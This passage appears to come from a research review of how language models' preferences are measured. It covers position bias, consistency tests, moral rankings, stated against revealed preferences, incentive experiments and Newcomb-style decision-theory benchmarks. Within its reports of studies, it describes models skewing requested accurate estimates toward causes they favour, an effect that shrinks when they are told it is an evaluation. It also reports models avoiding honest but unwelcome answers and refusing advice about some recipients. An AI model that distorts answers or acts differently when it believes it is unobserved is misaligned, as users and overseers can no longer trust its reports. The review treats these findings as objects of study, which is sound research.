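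Most of the evidence that position bias reflects indifference fits a habit of favouring one position equally well. Buchanan and Foster found that position bias affected choices mainly when the two options were close in utility. Indifference would have this effect, but so would a constant bonus for one position, which can reverse a choice only if the gap in scores is smaller than the bonus. On the pairs where they were least decided, GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B", which a habit would also produce. Averaging the two orders improves predictions under either explanation, because an option receives more than half the choices across both orders exactly when its own score is higher than the other's.

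The habit can also be unstable. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports two runs of the same comparison of film summaries on the same day. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. This instability makes it hard to see how the model could be using position as a signal, though GPT-3.5 is an old model. Averaging seems right for finding the direction of a preference, but it understates the preference's strength.

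Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, treat order-dependent choices as indifference in a method for assistants in cars. They count a model as preferring an item only if it picks that item in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. These ties need not fit into a ranking, since a model may tie x with y and y with z, but pick x over z in both orders. To get a ranking anyway, they give each item one point for every item it beats and half a point for every tie. This is useful in a product, but because the scoring produces a ranking from any set of answers, it is no evidence that the model had one to begin with.

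### Offering a neutral answer

A more direct test of indifference is to let the model say it is indifferent. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. They posed every pair in both directions and repeated each question three times. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, the model chose the midpoint in every comparison, so all the countries received the same score. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had reported. Khan and colleagues conclude that the model largely constructs such answers in response to the question's format.

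The result counts against reading "always A" as indifference. If GPT-4o had been indifferent and had shown it by favouring one position, its forced answers should have evened out when Khan and colleagues averaged the two directions. The averaged answers were still uneven, although the same model chose the neutral answer whenever it was available.

One possible explanation is training. Developers are likely to reward a model for treating lives as equally valuable, so the neutral answer may reflect a norm about what to say, while the forced choices reflect some other tendency. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny favouring one country when asked outright. Whether such a tendency counts as a preference depends partly on how it affects the model's behaviour elsewhere. If it appears only when the model cannot give a neutral answer, it will have little effect on a task in which the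 model can decline to choose.

Offering unequal numbers of lives would help distinguish these possibilities. A model that values lives equally should prefer saving 100 people in one country to saving ten in another. A model that still chose the midpoint would be refusing to compare the countries. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings rather than calculating exchange rates, so their experiment tests whether the hierarchy exists but not whether the ten-to-one figure is right.

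### Making one option slightly better

Someone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved A to B. Ajayi and colleagues used this to test whether models' choices extend sensibly to new options. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven tiers. Each ladder varied the quality of one thing but not its quantity, so a generator might go from poor to excellent, but the number of generators stayed the same. GPT-5.5 then checked the ladders, and the researchers kept the 100 out of 146 that passed every check. One check was whether GPT-5.5 could put the seven shuffled tiers in exactly the intended order.

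The experiment paired every tier with the same 30 comparison statements, 20 times each, with half the trials in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of the seven tiers of one ladder over one comparison statement. The monotonicity score is the percentage of curves that never fall from one tier to the next. The table also gives the results of direct comparisons between tiers and the percentage of curves with a statistically clear upward trend.

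| Model | Reasoning | Better tier chosen directly | Curves that never fall | Curves with a clear upward trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |

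The models nearly always recognised the better tier when they saw two tiers side by side, so the falling curves can't be explained by the models not knowing the intended order. The largest model was less consistent than Mini, with and without reasoning. At least within this family, that conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence grows with capability. Reasoning helped all three sizes, and Nano with reasoning did better than the largest model without it. But reasoning lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

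A model that ignores the tiers altogether can also score well, because a flat curve never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its average curve was nearly flat, and only 58% of its curves had a clear upward trend, the lowest share of any model. A flat curve can be sensible, since someone who would give up a generator of any quality to save a life would have one. Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised the monotonicity score but reduced the share of curves with a clear upward trend, so part of the apparent gain in coherence may come from flatter curves.

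### How a good fit and falling curves coexist

Ajayi and colleagues give the example of a ladder whose tiers beat a comparison statement 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% of the time. The curve fails because it drops two points, from 50% to 48%. A curve that stayed level at 49% for those two tiers and otherwise matched the data would explain more than 99.9% of the variation. Each curve has six steps, and it fails if any one of them is a fall. If every step had the same independent chance of a fall, GPT-5.4's score of 58.6% would correspond to a fall in about one step in twelve.

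The fit can be good despite these failures because it depends on the general trend. Ajayi and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairings and predicted the model's choices in them from the tier and the comparison statement. Their predictions gave a higher probability to a choice of the ladder statement than to a choice against it 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% after they shuffled the tiers. Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy measure is even less sensitive to these failures because it counts only which option the model favours, so a drop in the win rate from 90% to 80% doesn't affect it.

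A fall in win rate counts against a single ranking only if it crosses 50%. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), an economics paper on random choice, distinguishes several versions of transitivity for choosers whose answers vary. A single ranking needs only the weak version, which requires that if x beats y at least half the time, and y beats z at least half the time, then x beats z at least half the time. For example, tier 5 might nearly always beat tier 4 directly, while tier 4 beats a comparison statement 90% of the time and tier 5 beats it 80% of the time. All three can still be ranked, although the Thurstonian formula can't reproduce these numbers, because it implies that the better tier should do at least about as well against any third statement. If tier 4 instead beats the comparison statement 60% of the time and tier 5 only 40%, the choices form a cycle. Ajayi and colleagues found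 that models' win rates were mostly near 0% or 100%, so many of the falls probably do cross 50%, but the monotonicity score doesn't distinguish those falls from the ones that don't.

A low score can even come from a consistent ranking that is the reverse of the intended one. A version of GLM-4.5 with only pretraining scored 10.1%, although the tier predicted its choices on 99% of ladders. According to the study's supplementary material, its choices trended strongly in the opposite direction.

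Models rank options much more consistently when the options differ only in a number. In a refit of Thurstonian utilities, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.9998 between the number of people or animals saved and the fitted utility. Numbers are easier to compare than qualities. But the measure is also more lenient than the ladder test, because each fitted utility pools many comparisons instead of treating every opponent separately.

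Scores also seemed to depend on the topic. With reasoning, the average score was 89% for ladders about life and species and 39% for those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. This is possible, but there were only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom, so the difference may come from the particular statements.

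### Ranking moral principles

Psychologists have studied how people weigh moral principles by asking them to choose between wrongs. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions and asked which act was morally worse. The acts violated seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers used six groups of descriptions, from most to least severe, and presented each group in two orders. This gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 across the five models, and each set covered all 21 pairs of principles. The researchers turned reasoning off and read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", so the results contain no sampling error.

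In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking of the principles matched the direction of the model's choices for every pair. Coin flips would produce such a set only about once in 416 attempts. But the models seldom followed a ranking decisively. They chose the higher-ranked principle at least 90% of the time for every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2.

Reversing the order of the descriptions changed the result in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity group, producing either a different ranking or different violations of transitivity. In one severity group, Grok ranked physical care first with one order and sixth with the other.

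When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a single ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking matched none of the individual sets, and the researchers call it an aggregation artefact. Averaging can create a ranking where none existed. Suppose a model chooses x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% and x over z 30% in one set, and 40%, 40% and 90% in another. Each set is a cycle, but the averages of 65%, 65% and 60% rank x above y and y above z.

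The artefact would also affect Mazeika and colleagues' method, which averages over the two orders. Averaging can create a ranking that the model doesn't have, but it can also recover one hidden by a preference for the first position. Suppose that a model's scores for x, y and z are 2, 1 and 0, and that the first position adds a bonus of 1.5. If z comes before y, y before x, and z before x, the model will favour z over y, y over x, and x over z. These choices form a cycle, but averaging over the two orders recovers the ranking in the scores. Averaging over the severity groups is harder to defend, because the groups describe different acts. Wasson and colleagues averaged over both at once, so their result doesn't show which step created the ranking.

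The models' rankings may reflect the severity of the violations rather than the principles violated. In every group, human raters had judged the violations of physical care more severe than those of loyalty, so a model that responded only to severity would also tend to put physical care above loyalty.

### One ordering or several

A model might have several consistent rankings and switch between them. Suppose that for each choice it draws one of three rankings with equal probability: A, B, C; or B, C, A; or C, A, B. It will choose A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time. Its more frequent choices form a cycle, although every choice came from a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in voting in the eighteenth century.

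*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied the idea to seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which American city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders with four wordings.

Chawla and colleagues first tested for strong transitivity, which requires that if x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time, then x beats z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Nearly all combinations of model and task violated this by more than chance would explain, and violations remained when they fixed the wording and order. They conclude that no single ordering can account for the choices.

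That conclusion goes too far, because the test assumes every item is equally noisy. Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome its own variance. Suppose outcomes x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 7.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Then y beats z 84% of the time but x beats z only 76% of the time, which breaks the strong condition even though the means rank them x, y, z. Some of the observed choices are harder to explain this way. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If those rates are accurate, no single ranking fits them.

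Chawla and colleagues tested whether several orderings would do better than one by fitting a mixture of up to five. For each comparison, the mixture draws an ordering at random, using fitted weights, and generates a choice from it with some noise. They tested its predictions on pairs left out of the fitting, so extra parameters alone would not guarantee success. The mixture matched or beat a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. The single-ordering baseline gave all items equal noise, so it is unclear whether one ordering with a separate variance for each item would have predicted as well as the mixture.

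On the car dilemmas, one ordering was enough to account for Gemma 4 31B's choices, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's took nearly five. Gemma's ordering put children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. It resembled the ordering behind 59% of human choices. Another 26% of human choices came from an ordering that favoured people of high status.

Chawla and colleagues write of a "parliament of thoughts", but they claim only that models behave as if they had several orderings. These orderings need not be rival systems of values, since several models also needed more than one for city populations, which are a matter of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest American city, third in two of its orderings and forty-first in the dominant one. The researchers attribute this to persistent confusion about particular items. Some orderings might also reflect the wording of the question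 or the position of the options, which the mixture does not take into account.

Wasson and colleagues also tested whether any mixture of rankings could exactly reproduce the choice probabilities in the moral experiment, and only 13 of the 60 sets passed. This seems to support the opposite conclusion, but an exact match is a strict requirement. If a model chooses x over y and y over z every time, but x over z only 99% of the time, no mixture of rankings fits, because any ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. A mixture that misses by one percentage point fails the test but can still predict new choices better than a single ranking does.

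A stronger test would ask a model several questions in one conversation and the same questions in separate ones. If the model adopted one ordering for a whole conversation, its answers within that conversation should be more consistent with each other. The mixture draws a new ordering for every comparison, so its success doesn't show whether a model keeps one ordering throughout a conversation.

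## Whether a ranking holds in other tasks and affects what models do

A model can answer a questionnaire consistently even if its answers have no bearing on what else it does. If a person would rather fund malaria nets than an opera house, we usually expect them to choose the nets in other settings too, to say they care more about malaria if we ask, and to work harder for the nets. In 2026, researchers looked for all three in language models.

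### The same question in a different task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* put the same A-or-B questions to five models in five contexts. In one, the model saw only the question. In the others, it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The prompt told the model to reason within that task before choosing, but didn't ask it to play a different character. The study collected over 1.2 million choices.

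In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on four matters of taste, such as which has better "vibes", and on two more factual matters, democracy and life expectancy. The researchers compared each model's choices on each question between every pair of contexts and found a significant difference in 37% of these comparisons. The rate for Llama-3.3-70B alone was also 37%, compared with 10% when the researchers only paraphrased the prompt and 5% when they changed the temperature. At their significance threshold, chance alone would produce a rate of 5%.

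In another experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes involving human lives, animals, money, world events, the powers of AI systems and the model's own future. The rankings were broadly similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the average move was 2.5 places. Disasters such as nuclear war kept their positions, while the order among human lives in different regions was less stable. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script context and for none in the other contexts.

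The exchange rates between outcomes shifted more. The researchers calculated these rates by setting the utility of "no change" to zero in every context and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. The invented figures below illustrate a shift.

| Context | Utility of saving a life | Utility of a million dollars | Exchange rate | Chance of saving the life that is worth a sure million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
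| Question alone | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 33% |
| School essay | 3.7 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 14% |

The model ranks the life above the money in both contexts. But if these utilities also described its choices between gambles, its decisions would differ between the two contexts. Given a choice between a sure million dollars and a 20% chance of saving the life, it would take the money when it saw the question alone and the 20% chance when it was writing the essay.

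The exchange rate in this example rises by a factor of 2.47, the median ratio the researchers found between a pair's highest and lowest rates across the five contexts. Some of that difference is noise, since the highest of five estimates would exceed the lowest even if the underlying rate stayed the same. When the researchers compared two contexts at a time, the typical ratio was 1.55. For rates between lives and large sums of money, the median ratio of highest to lowest was 1.89.

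A model can reasonably answer differently in different contexts. A speechwriter chooses examples to suit the audience without changing their own views, and these prompts told the models to reason within the task. The models may have been predicting what a teacher or a Reddit reader would want, and the experiment can't distinguish this from a change in preference. This explanation is less convincing for factual questions, since facts such as life expectancy don't depend on where somebody writes about them. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices on the life expectancy question differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of contexts.

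Even if every shift were reasonable, a utility function fitted to bare questions would poorly predict the model's choices in other tasks. Bare questions are also not a neutral average of the other contexts, because all five models were more favourable to the richer countries of the Global North when answering them than on average, and more favourable to the Global South in the video script. A news publisher that wants to know how a model weighs outcomes should therefore test it while it writes news.

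### What models say they value

A stated preference is what a model says it prefers or values, and a revealed preference is what its choices in concrete cases imply. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 24 models, using 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For stated preferences, the researchers asked the models which of two values should generally take priority. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions. An earlier project had labelled each action with the values that support it. When a model chose an action, that counted as a win for the action's values.

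This gave two rankings of the 16 values for each model. Mahajan and colleagues measured how well the two rankings agreed by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. They then varied whether the model could answer "equal" or "it depends" instead of choosing a side.

| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
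|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must choose | Generally higher, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

When neutral answers were available, models chose them for 48.2% to 100% of the questions about values. In the dilemmas, most Llama models still usually chose an action, while some Mistral models almost never did.

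Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, which helps explain all three results. When a model has no settled preference between two values, a forced choice adds noise to its stated ranking, and allowing a neutral answer removes that noise. But if a model gives neutral answers to 98% of the dilemmas, only 60 of the 3,000 remain for ranking 16 values. The low correlations in the last row may therefore reflect a shortage of data more than a conflict between the models' stated rankings and their choices.

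The size of the gap therefore means little unless we know which answers the researchers allowed. "It depends" can also be the best answer to a general question about values. For example, a doctor may decline to say whether honesty matters more than privacy and still decide sensibly about a particular patient.

Some of the disagreement does seem real. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt and told it to choose the action supported by the higher-ranked value. This rarely brought the two rankings closer, and for Claude models it consistently moved them further apart. The result resembles the mismatch that Yamin and colleagues found between reported and inferred costs in medical decisions.

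### Choosing a task and then doing it

The dilemmas in *Mind the Gap* are hypothetical, since nothing happens when the model picks an action. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue that such choices don't reveal preferences in the economist's sense. They instead had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose.

In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a set number of times and doing it twice as many times. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. For the same amount of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. This difference grew with capability, so a general preference for short answers can't account for it. However, models might choose the shorter version of a mechanical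 task to avoid mistakes rather than because they dislike tedium.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had models choose which of two questions to answer. They took 180 questions from Quora and added 20 designed to elicit the mostly contemplative text that models produce when free to write about anything. Nearly every model preferred the added questions to the others. Models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Their rankings of question types were largely similar, with a median rank correlation of 0.79.

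These choices affect what the model does next, so they are better evidence about its behaviour than answers to a questionnaire. It is less clear that having to do the chosen task matters to the model. Economists can pay people according to their choices because they already know that people want money, but nobody has independent evidence that a language model minds sorting 160 words. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a preference as a disposition to choose, but that leaves open whether a model would work harder for an outcome it prefers.

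### Offering a preferred outcome for good work

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* directly tests whether a model's ranking of outcomes affects what it does in other tasks. The researchers first fitted utilities to the forced choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were policies or numbers of lives saved in groups defined by nationality, religion or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

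The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote two entries from prompts that differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged which entry was better without seeing the sponsor's promise.

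If preferred outcomes motivated the models, the entries written for those outcomes should have won clearly more than half of the contests. They won 51.2% (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

The researchers also checked that writing quality could change and that the judges would notice. The table shows how often the first version in each comparison won, excluding ties.

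| Comparison | First version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make the greatest possible effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on) against "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

Instructions to try harder improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations. The figure for harmful causes excludes outright refusals, so the models wrote worse entries for these causes even when they complied. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes didn't reliably increase the advantage of the preferred one. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

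The confidence interval rules out a large average effect, but not a small one. The percentages also exclude ties, which the judges declared in more than half of the main contests. The judges could therefore have missed a subtle effect.

There is a more theoretical objection, which is that an expected-utility maximiser might not work harder for a better prize. Suppose that effort e gives a chance p(e) of winning a prize of utility u, and that the effort costs c(e). The maximiser chooses the effort for which

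p(e) × u − c(e)

is highest. If effort costs nothing, it should do its best for any prize with positive utility, whether the prize saves one life or a thousand. Equal quality in both conditions would then be exactly what the theory predicts.

But the control experiment counts against the explanation that the models were already doing their best. Both versions of the prompt promised money for healthcare at a children's hospital, presumably a good outcome for these models, and telling them to try harder still helped. Entries written for high-ranked outcomes also did no better than those written without the effort instruction, winning 48.6% of the time. For these tasks, the fitted utilities predict the models' forced choices well but don't seem to work as incentives.

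### Did the models believe the promise?

A model may ignore the prize because it doesn't believe that a sponsor will really pay. Harmful causes changed the quality of the writing in the same kind of competition, but that only partly answers this objection. A model trained to avoid helping with harmful projects could write worse whenever such a project appears in the prompt, even if it thinks the whole competition is invented.

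Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Value Leakage*. They asked models for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user had a bet with a friend, and that they would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In half of the trials, the causes were swapped. They set each threshold at the model's median answer without a bet, so the estimates of a model that ignored the donation would favor the good cause about half the time.

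Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave answers on the good side about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. So the promised donation affected the answers even though the prompt asked for accuracy. When the researchers added a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the effect shrank on average, as one would expect if it mattered whether the donation seemed real.

This makes it less plausible that models generally disregard promised donations. The models in the writing competition may still not have believed in theirs, since the two experiments used mostly different models. The tasks also differ, because moving an estimate across a threshold is easy and directly determines where the money goes, while better writing only raises the chance of winning. Finally, Betley and colleagues compared a good cause with a bad one, not outcomes from the top and bottom of a fitted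 ranking. A model could favour good causes in general without its finer rankings affecting what it does.

### Advice, refusals and persistence

Preferences are more clearly connected with behaviour when the task is to judge between the same options. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) ranked 72 potential donation recipients by the preferences of five unnamed leading models. In separate conversations, they asked each model which of two recipients a user should donate to. The rankings from preferences and from advice had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

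These results show that the rankings carry over from one conversation to another, which matters to anyone who asks a model where to donate. But "which do you prefer?" and "which should I support?" are similar questions. A model that had learned which organisations people usually praise could use that knowledge to answer both, even if it had no goal of getting money to any of them. Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect learned associations more than the pursuit of goals.

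The models also refused to give advice more often when the choice included recipients they ranked low. Slama and colleagues repeated each question until they got a usable answer, and the number of attempts correlated with a recipient's place in the ranking at 0.57 to 0.83. A norm could explain part of this pattern. If a model has learned to stay neutral about controversial organisations, it may rank them low and also decline to recommend them. Consistent with this, three of the models cited neutrality in 27% to 30% of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of recipients, but in only 1% to 2% of those involving the most-preferred quarter.

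The connection mostly disappeared when the task had nothing to do with judging the recipients. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading-comprehension questions would win money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no reliable difference. Even the clearest improvement was less than one percentage point. The researchers found no effect on harder tasks that required web searches or breaking into test systems, but they used only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect. They suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to do good work regardless of who benefits.

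Preferences may affect how long a model keeps trying at a task more than how well it does the task. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues told models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a recipient, using a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before the model gave up. The average number of attempts correlated with how much the model said it would like a donation to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model was tested on at most 17 recipients, so the lowest of these correlations could easily be due to chance. The recipients also differ in ways other than how much the model likes them. For example, a model might give up sooner on a payment that looks suspicious.

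Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the most attempts when the user let them choose the recipient. They made fewer when the user named one of the same recipients, so a utility function that depends only on who gets the money can't explain how many attempts they made.

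## Choices that are evidence about a prediction or a copy

When a model recommends a kidney test, its recommendation doesn't change how likely the patient is to be ill. But in a Newcomb-like problem, the choice is evidence about something it doesn't cause, such as a prediction somebody has already made or a copy's choice. In these problems, the probability of an outcome "if the chooser takes the act" has two meanings, which can lead to opposite choices.

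### Causal and evidential expected utility

The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. The chooser can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor that has been right in 99% of past cases has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing.

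Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given the news that the chooser takes act a. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks them by

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × u(o)

where do(a) means that something from outside sets the act to a and leaves everything that the act doesn't cause as it was. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain how a researcher could estimate the two kinds of probability. For EDT, it is enough to watch similar agents choose and record what they get. For CDT, the researcher has to assign the acts at random, in a way that the predictor could not have foreseen.

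If dollars measure utility and m is the chance that the million is in the box, the two theories give these values:

| Act | EDT, with a 99% accurate predictor | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | m × 1,000,000 |
| Take both | 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 | m × 1,000,000 + 1,000 |

Under CDT, two-boxing is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever m is, because the choice can't change what is already in the box. CDT's defenders can accept that the predictor is reliable. Many of them would commit to one-boxing before the prediction, since that would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. One-boxers reply that they nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand.

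### Why one answer identifies no theory

The evidential answer depends on the prizes and on the predictor's accuracy, q. If the opaque box may hold M dollars and the transparent one holds 1,000, one-boxing has the higher evidential value when

q × M > q × 1,000 + (1 − q) × (M + 1,000)

which simplifies to q > 1/2 + 500/M. For a million dollars, the threshold is 50.05%, so a predictor barely better than a coin flip is enough. For 1,001 dollars it is 99.95%. If the predictor is 99% accurate and the prize is 1,001 dollars, one-boxing is worth about 991 dollars and two-boxing about 1,010, so a follower of EDT takes both boxes, as a follower of CDT does.

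One-boxing for a million dollars therefore shows little about how someone chooses. They might follow EDT, have read that one-boxing is correct, or lean heavily towards CDT but hedge. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing gains 979,000 dollars if EDT is right and loses 1,000 if CDT is right. Someone who weighs those amounts by their confidence in each theory will take one box if they give EDT more than about a 0.1% chance of being right. With 1,001 dollars instead of a million and a perfect predictor, one-boxing gains only one dollar if EDT is right, so they would need to be about 99.9% confident in EDT to take one box.

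A series of questions that varies the predictor's stated accuracy is more informative than a single question. If the prize is 2,000 dollars and the accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, a follower of EDT switches from two boxes to one once the accuracy passes 75%, while a follower of CDT always takes both. Someone who has only learned that one-boxing is right takes one box at every accuracy.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, evaluates the chooser's decision rule instead of the single act. It counts the rule's effects everywhere the rule operates, including in a copy or a predictor's model of the chooser. FDT and EDT agree on the standard Newcomb's problem but differ when both boxes are transparent and the chooser can see the million. Under EDT the chooser takes both boxes, because the choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Under FDT the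 chooser takes only the box with the million, because the predictor puts the million there for choosers whose rule is to take one box when they see it.

In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. CDT and FDT permit someone who enjoys smoking to smoke. On a simple reading of EDT, they should abstain because smoking is evidence that they have the lesion. Many defenders of EDT reject that reading with the "tickle defence". They argue that the smoker already feels the urge to smoke, and that acting on this urge adds no evidence about the lesion beyond the urge itself.

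| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, a million dollars, 99% accuracy | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Newcomb, 1,001 dollars, 99% accuracy | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Transparent boxes, million visible | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Disputed | Smoke |

### Knowing a theory and agreeing with it

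A model can explain CDT, endorse it when asked for an opinion, apply it when a prompt says to, or act on it in a task where nobody mentions it. Each of these needs its own test because a model could do one without the others, just as a philosophy student can explain CDT perfectly in an exam and think it is wrong.

The Decision Theory Benchmark (DTBench), created by a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a model's reasoning about decision theory separately from its attitudes. It has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes the scores. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test whether a model can reason about situations such as meeting a copy of itself. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing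 in Newcomb's problem. Experts disagree about these, so scoring them would treat an opinion as a mistake. Epoch AI scores only the 407 and separately records how often a model's attitudes match evidential decision theory (EDT).

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that, as of August 2026, Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the 407 questions right, compared with 40% for guessing. They think a perfect reasoner would score at or very near 100%, so the best models have little room left to improve on this part of the test.

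The attitudes are harder to interpret. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's published evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, discusses a graph in which Claude models that did better on the questions with correct answers also gave more EDT answers on the attitude questions. The relationship was nearly linear. Yet Opus 4.7 denied endorsing EDT when asked directly. The commentary suggests that capable models are moving towards something like FDT, which the benchmark doesn't measure. Members of the DTBench team replied that EDT and FDT almost always agree on these questions, so the trend fits both theories equally well.

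Some attitude questions also measure things other than a preference between CDT and EDT. In one, an AI assistant notices that a user's program will train an agent to follow CDT more than EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the user. Opus 4.7 answered "no" in all four runs, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone who accepts EDT could easily think the assistant has no such duty. The team found 16 questions with this kind of confound among those on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT.

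Asking models directly for their opinion avoids that difficulty. Two leading models of 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 answers. This is good evidence about what they endorse, but it doesn't show what they would do in a negotiation with a copy.

### Surveys of one-boxing

In June 2025, the blog post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* asked nine models, "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" All nine chose one box, though Mistral Small first declined to answer and had to be told to pick. The prompt did not give the prizes or the predictor's accuracy, so the models had to supply them from memory. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, assumed a predictor that was more than 99% reliable.

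An informal survey in early 2026 asked seven newer models for their "personal answers", and all of them one-boxed as well. The surveyor then asked whether they would change their answers if the prize were $1,001. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes, and Gemini 3 became much less confident. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed with one box but wrote that the size of the million had been part of the attraction.

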